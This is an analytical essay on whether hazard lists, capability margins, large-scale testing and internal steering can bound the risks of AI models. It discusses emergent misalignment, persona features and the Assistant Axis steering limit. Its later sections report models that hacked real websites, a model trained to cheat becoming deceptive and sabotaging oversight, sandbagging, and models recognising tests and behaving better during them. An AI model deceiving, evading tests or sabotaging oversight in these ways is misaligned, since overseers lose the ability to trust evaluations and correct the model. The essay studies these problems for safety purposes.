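Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic designed Model 2 for internal work and deliberately gave it fewer general skills. If so, a developer can raise an ability on its hazard list by 12.5 percentage points with little effect on the model's general score. This is one test at one company, but it matters because a developer has a strong commercial reason to build such a model and no need to release it.

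A general score can therefore help testers decide when to run hazard tests, provided they allow a margin for error. A regulator who relied on the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability about seven months too late. On the cyber index, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March 2026 and Mythos Preview scored 165 a month later, while the leading models had reached only 171 by late October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Even so, the average rate of increase over a year would have given little warning of an eight-point difference between models released a month apart.

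### Does the weakest ability set the limit?

Most hazard lists focus on unusually high levels of one dangerous ability. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, argue that a model's general level of ability matters too. A biological attack or a complicated computer intrusion requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, so a model that excels at one of these but is poor at the others may be unable to carry it out.

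Morris and colleagues argue that a rising floor may be a sign that a model is becoming able to combine skills in a long plan. They argue that it may also make new spikes more likely, because a generally stronger model is easier to develop into a specialist. They offer no data for either claim and call for research on how unevenness relates to real risks. The first claim follows fairly directly from the fact that attacks have several necessary parts. The second fits the broad trends in the institute's tests, but Model 2 shows that an ability can also rise while the floor hardly moves.

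The floor argument needs a different formula from the four-axis index, which lets one ability make up for another. When every part of a plan is essential, the result depends on whichever ability is lowest relative to the level the plan requires.

The table below compares two invented models and a person, with each ability rated from 0 to 10. Attack A requires level 5 in all four abilities. Attack B requires level 8 in coding and specialist knowledge, and level 5 in the other two. When a person and a model work together, the pair has the higher of their two levels in each ability.

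| Attacker | Planning | Coding | Specialist knowledge | Practical judgement | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 8 | 9 | 9 | 2 | Fails | Fails |
| Model Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Person | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Fails | Fails |
| Person with P | 8 | 9 | 9 | 5 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Person with Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Succeeds | Fails |

Model P has a higher average than model Q (7 compared with 6), but only Q can carry out an attack alone. If a person supplies the judgement P lacks, P becomes more dangerous than Q. Testing P alone would therefore underestimate what a person could do with it.

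Real attackers do combine their skills with those of AI models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that the danger extends well beyond AI writing exploits, because attackers use models at every stage of an operation and can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The people in these cases chose the targets and combined the parts of each operation. Such attackers don't need a model that is competent at every task, since they can use it wherever it is strong.

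Tools can also fill gaps in a model's abilities. The AI Security Institute found that the best software built around a model raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024. In biology, models with access to search and databases could find the DNA sequences needed to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering. They still struggled to complete the design, sometimes because they put the sequences in the wrong order. This weakness limited the models when they worked alone, but a trained biologist could have corrected the order.

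Some gaps are harder to fill because the helper has to notice the model's mistake, which is difficult if the model is working far beyond the helper's own knowledge. Many of the consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong advice about a company's brands even though they had the skills to do the analysis themselves. The table leaves out this difficulty by giving each pair the better of the two levels.

Anthropic's thresholds reflect both sides of the argument, although the policy doesn't describe them this way. The threshold for new weapons is based on a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and lacks only a rare expert. One unusually strong ability in the model could be enough, because the team provides everything else. The threshold for sabotage concerns a system acting on its own, so a serious weakness in planning or concealment offers some protection. Morris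 and colleagues similarly suggest that a very uneven system poses less risk of escaping human control, since it would still depend on people to do what it can't.

A low floor therefore gives some reassurance about what a model might do by itself, but very little about how people might use it. The reassurance about models acting alone may not last, because a system that can call on other AI models could use them to make up for its weaknesses without human help.

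### What the lists leave out

The lists have changed often, and not only through additions. Anthropic's record of changes shows that in October 2024 it stopped treating the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it split that threshold in two and added another for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The 2026 rewrite reorganised the list again. Anthropic then revised the threshold for new weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July, which it says has been hard to turn into a practical test.

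Revisions like these can reflect learning, but they also make the axes less dependable, because a company can change a threshold as a model approaches it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He also worries that the May revision considers only models replacing scarce experts and neglects other routes to new weapons.

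Cryptography is a good test of whether a short list can cover what matters. Banks, messaging services and software updates rely on encryption and digital signatures that are secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. The AI Security Institute includes cryptography among its narrow cyber tasks, and some of its other tests involve getting past cryptographic checks in software. A model can often pass such tests by finding a mistake in how a programmer used a sound method.

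Finding a weakness in an encryption method itself is mathematical research. A model might become good at it through training in mathematics, with no training in hacking, and OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication shows that AI can now settle hard questions in neighbouring fields. The maintainers of a program can usually repair an ordinary flaw in it, but a broken encryption method would expose every program that relies on it, and replacing it everywhere could take years.

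None of the four frameworks lists this ability separately. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU could treat the resulting attack as a cyber hazard, but tests based on software flaws would not measure the mathematical ability behind it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security. That could include cryptography, but the examples given are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, and Anthropic's evaluations currently cover only AI.

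A longer list would help with cryptography, but it would not show that the list was complete, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the August report, describes the report's three threat models as not exhaustive. For misalignment, the report examines eight pathways by which a model might cause a catastrophe, and argues that this is enough to assess the overall risk.

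Mowshowitz disagrees with that last step. He argues that success against eight known pathways would be good evidence about a ninth only if the safety measures had been designed without knowledge of the eight. Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind, so their success is weaker evidence about a danger nobody has thought of. He still considers the list useful for finding specific problems.

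He points to incidents in 2026 that did not fit the lists well. Anthropic's main misalignment scenarios involve a model causing harm deliberately, but he considers most of the damage from that year's failures at OpenAI, which led to the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, incidental. Anthropic had a related problem. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

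## Could limits on a few measures rule out dangerous behaviour?

A regulator with a complete list of hazards would still need a way to keep a model safe on all of them. The simplest plan is to limit one general capability score, because hazardous skills mostly rise and fall with it. Whether that works depends on how far a single skill can stray from the level the score predicts. The plan also assumes that limiting a model's capabilities will limit its behaviour.

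### How wide must the margin be?

In an invented example, each of 50 hazardous skills has a danger line, the level at which the skill becomes a serious threat. General ability explains 90% of the variance in each skill, and the residuals account for the other 10%. If each skill has a standard deviation of 1 across models, the residuals have a standard deviation of √0.10, or 0.316. Based on its general score, a new model is predicted to be 0.6 below the danger line on every skill.

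A skill crosses its line if its residual is above 0.6, which is 1.9 times the residuals' standard deviation. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, each skill has a 2.9% chance of crossing. But the model has 50 skills that might cross. If their residuals are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.971⁵⁰, or 77%.

To bring that down to 5%, each skill's own chance must fall to about 0.1%. This takes a margin of 3.08 × 0.316, or about 0.97. Longer lists need wider margins, but not by much:

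| Skills on the list | Margin that keeps the chance of any crossing at 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 1.17 |
| 5,000 | 1.35 |

How accurately the measures predict each skill matters more than how many skills are on the list. Zhu's average of benchmark scores accounted for 77% of the variation in work and tool-use benchmarks. If hazardous skills were only as predictable as those benchmarks, a list of 50 skills would need a margin of about 1.48.

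The assumption of independence matters less than it might seem. If one training method lifted all 50 skills together, the chance of a crossing at the original margin of 0.6 would be only 2.9%, because the skills would all cross or all stay below. The chance that any skill crosses cannot exceed the sum of the skills' individual chances, so a margin of 0.98 keeps that chance at 5% or less however the residuals are related.

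This is a sensible way to set a limit when the list is known, someone has measured where danger begins, and the residuals are well behaved. The safety factor of 1.5 in aircraft structural rules is a similar margin. Engineers can choose it because they know what loads to expect and have tested the materials many times.

A normal distribution makes extreme values very rare, but nobody has shown that AI skills follow one. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom can have the same standard deviation but produces extreme values more often. If the residuals followed it, the margin of 0.97 would leave each skill with a 0.64% chance of crossing, and the chance that at least one skill on the list would cross would be 28% instead of 5%.

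Developers can also raise a single skill on purpose. Training that raised one skill by 0.97 without changing the general score would use up the margin and leave an even chance that the skill crosses its line. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 gained far more on a test of its ability to replace researchers than in general ability, which suggests that such training is possible. No margin covers a skill missing from the list, such as finding weaknesses in encryption methods.

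### Equal ability, different behaviour

Some harms don't require a high level of any skill. A model that confidently invents a drug dose can hurt someone without knowing much about medicine. Limits on ability do little to prevent such harms, because equally capable models can behave very differently.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, out of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results for two models, each run at its highest reasoning setting, that both scored 53 on the company's general index. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15%.

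Combining those rates with the models' accuracy gives the following results for every 100 questions:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong answers | 7.5 | 19 |
| Declined | 42.5 | 18 |
| Correct minus wrong | 42.5 | 44 |

The bottom row closely matches the overall scores that Artificial Analysis published for this benchmark, 42 and 43. GPT-6 Astra gets 13 more questions right, so someone who checks every answer might prefer it, but someone who acts on the answers without checking would make more than twice as many mistakes with it. The overall scores are too close to show this difference.

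The hallucination rate doesn't reliably fall as models improve. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the general index but had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The two models' rates may not be strictly comparable, since Artificial Analysis was by then using version 1.1 of the benchmark. A low rate doesn't indicate a strong model either. The lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

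Mowshowitz sees a wider gap of the same kind in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he describes as very intelligent but very unwise. He says it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one critic's judgement rather than a measurement, though he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative.

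A company could set a separate limit on guessing, since it is easy to measure. But guessing is only one of many behaviours, and a limit based on tests is useful only if the model behaves similarly on untested requests.

### Why tests of software leave gaps

Engineers can test a wing at two angles and trust it at the angles between them because its behaviour changes smoothly. Software lacks this smoothness. A program can follow one set of instructions when a number is positive and a different set when it is negative, so a tiny change in the input can change everything the program does next. The computer scientist David Parnas made this argument about missile-defence software in the 1980s.

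In February 2007, twelve F-22 fighters had this problem while flying from Hawaii to Japan on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. A retired Air Force general told CNN that their navigation, communications and fuel systems crashed as they crossed the International Date Line, according to iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash*. Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) reports that the pilots tried rebooting without success and that tanker aircraft escorted them. The Air Force confirmed a software problem in the navigation system but would not discuss the details with FlightGlobal. The manufacturer had a patch within 48 hours, according to Time.

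iTnews suggests that the trouble came from the change in longitude, from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east. Those two positions are only about a kilometre apart. However, programs often store western longitudes as negative numbers, so the value would jump from −179.99 to 180. A program that subtracted one from the other to find how far the aircraft had moved would get 359.99 degrees, almost a full circuit of the Earth. The actual fault may have been different, but errors of this kind are common.

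The pilots could not have predicted the problem from the fighters' speed, altitude or load factor, or from successful flights at 120, 140 and 160 degrees west. A tester who assumed that behaviour changes smoothly would still have found those flights reassuring.

Engineers have a theory that predicts when a wing will stall, but we have none that predicts which small changes to a language model's input will have large effects. A typing mistake that would stop an ordinary program from running rarely changes a model's answer much, while adding the word "not" to a request should change the answer completely. AI agents also write and run ordinary programs, in which one wrong character can make a command delete the wrong files.

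The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Safety Envelope Testing* recommends testing a system near or beyond the limits of its intended use, such as a self-driving car in extreme weather, and measuring how its performance declines. The limitations it lists include the difficulty of covering every boundary condition and the risk that results will not carry over to new situations.

### Can enough tests make up for this?

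Testers can also treat failures as random events and estimate how often the system fails by running a very large number of tests. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. Testers who see no failures in that many trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p.

For aircraft functions whose failure would be catastrophic, the usual target is less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.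 They also found that models of how reliability grows as programmers fix faults do not avoid the need for excessive testing. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

An AI company can run requests much faster than an aircraft maker can accumulate flying hours. But a person or a reliable program has to judge the answers, and strictly speaking the count of tests starts again whenever the company changes the model. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of future use, which is hard to achieve because people keep finding new uses for the same model.

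In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce the bad behaviour, which is more informative than checking whether a single answer did. They could often calculate this from the probabilities the model gave to the words of a harmful answer. Many queries that looked harmless had a small but nonzero chance of producing the behaviour, and much of the risk came from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

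As the number of queries grows, the riskiest one among them tends to get worse in a predictable way. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the riskiest queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in the odds.

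| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure and might approve the model. According to the forecast, a failure is likely once many more people use the model.

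Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, they came that close 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. They also forecast how often models with various assigned roles would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error for the worst role was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on the questions that mattered most, where no role in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice.

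They compared their method with a simpler one, which was to fit a normal distribution to all the scores. The simpler method underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, and theirs did so 34% of the time. Anyone who sets a safety margin by assuming a normal distribution also risks underestimating the worst case.

The method makes rare failures of a known kind more predictable as the number of queries grows, which is real progress. But the forecasts cover only behaviours that the testers chose to look for, and the largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. They point out that attackers adapt to the model and that users put it to new uses, but they did not study what happens when the kind of query changes. The method therefore does not make behaviour more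 predictable under such changes.

### One bad habit and many others

Limits would be easier to set if many kinds of bad behaviour had a common cause inside the model. The best evidence for such a cause began with a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

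In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this result and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they trained some copies of GPT-4o on correct answers and others on wrong ones, then tested them all on 44 unrelated prompts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. For example, when a user wanted to make money quickly, a copy trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

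The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers without giving it any examples. A reward carries much less information than an example, so they suspect that this training drew on something already in the model.

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A particular pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers is called a direction. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present, and they can steer the model by adding more of it or taking some away. Wang and colleagues used a second network to break the activations down into 2.1 million directions, called features. They selected the 1,000 features that had increased most after the bad training, steered the model with each one, and found the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

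The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and removing it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. The change in this feature alone separated the aligned copies from the misaligned ones perfectly. Its activity also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

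Later work supports this picture. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that steering single features could make an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned one to nearly normal behaviour. They traced the features to web pages with stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier findings that separately trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same direction in their activations.

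These results are the strongest evidence for a small behavioural envelope. If one measurement inside a model can reveal a tendency to recommend crimes, give dangerous advice and seek power, these behaviours don't each need a separate axis.

But different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature matched any of these mixtures. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a feature linked to sarcasm could reduce its accuracy. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions.

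In an additional experiment, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, so it would have met a limit on that score, even though it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was more active than before the training, which suggests that examining the model's internal activity could have revealed a problem the test missed.

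Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was fairly easy. They knew what bad behaviour to look for, it was common enough to detect without much sampling, and they could compare the same model before and after a short training run. A developer looking for an unknown problem after months of varied training would have none of these advantages.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a wider range of characters and then tried to keep models within a safe part of the map. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, including reviewer, pirate and ghost. They averaged each model's activations for each role and applied principal component analysis to the averages.

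Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance between roles. The first component was very similar in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were at one end and fantastical characters at the other. The model's normal helpful assistant character was near the extreme of the same end as the consultants and reviewers. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis", which runs from the average of the other roles to the normal assistant.

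During conversations, models stayed near the assistant end of this axis when simulated users asked for help with coding or writing, and drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a model encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts after it had drifted.

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. If h is the list of activations, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the minimum, each step applies:

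h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v is the model's current position on the axis. If the minimum is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2 units of v, and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. Flight computers on some airliners similarly stop the pilot from raising the wing's angle of attack past a set limit.

Lu and colleagues tested the limit by giving two of the models 1,100 prompts to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. The limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. When they reran the conversation with the distressed user with the limit on, the model identified the signs of distress.

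A 60% reduction is valuable but far from a bound. Without the limit, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Even at the lowest rate, 65%, a 60% reduction still leaves about 26% of the prompts getting harmful answers.

Position on the axis also predicts harm only moderately well. In one of the models, its correlation with the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounted for at most 27% of the variation in that rate. For example, angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon. The character components covered only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think most of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

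The researchers suspect that their list of roles missed some dimensions of character, and that a straight line cannot capture everything about the assistant. They did not test any of the most capable models or any trained to reason at length. Only someone with access to a model's internals can apply the limit, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

### When a model recognises the test

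Unlike a wing on a test rig, a language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote during some safety tests that it was probably being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Mowshowitz lists deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, which means scoring below one's real ability, among his worries about GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers therefore can't rule out that models change their behaviour because of a test, though these sources don't establish how often it happens.

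Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial.

A model that recognises only some tests as tests could still badly mislead testers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations of a certain kind. With 300 realistic tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If the model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, the failure rate under test drops to 0.1% and the chance of seeing a failure falls to 26%, or to zero however many tests are run if it recognises them all.

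The forecasts of Jones and colleagues would have the same problem, because they start from probabilities measured during tests. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and monitor the model after release, but monitoring may detect harm only after it has happened.

Measurements inside the model might get around this problem, since the toxic persona feature became more active in the cheating model even though its answers passed the main test. Wang and colleagues could also pick out the relevant features without using any questions about misalignment, because the toxic persona feature and three related ones were among the 100 whose activity rose most on the training data alone. However, they still relied on test questions that bring out the harm to confirm that a feature causes it, and they don't know how well the method would work without those questions.
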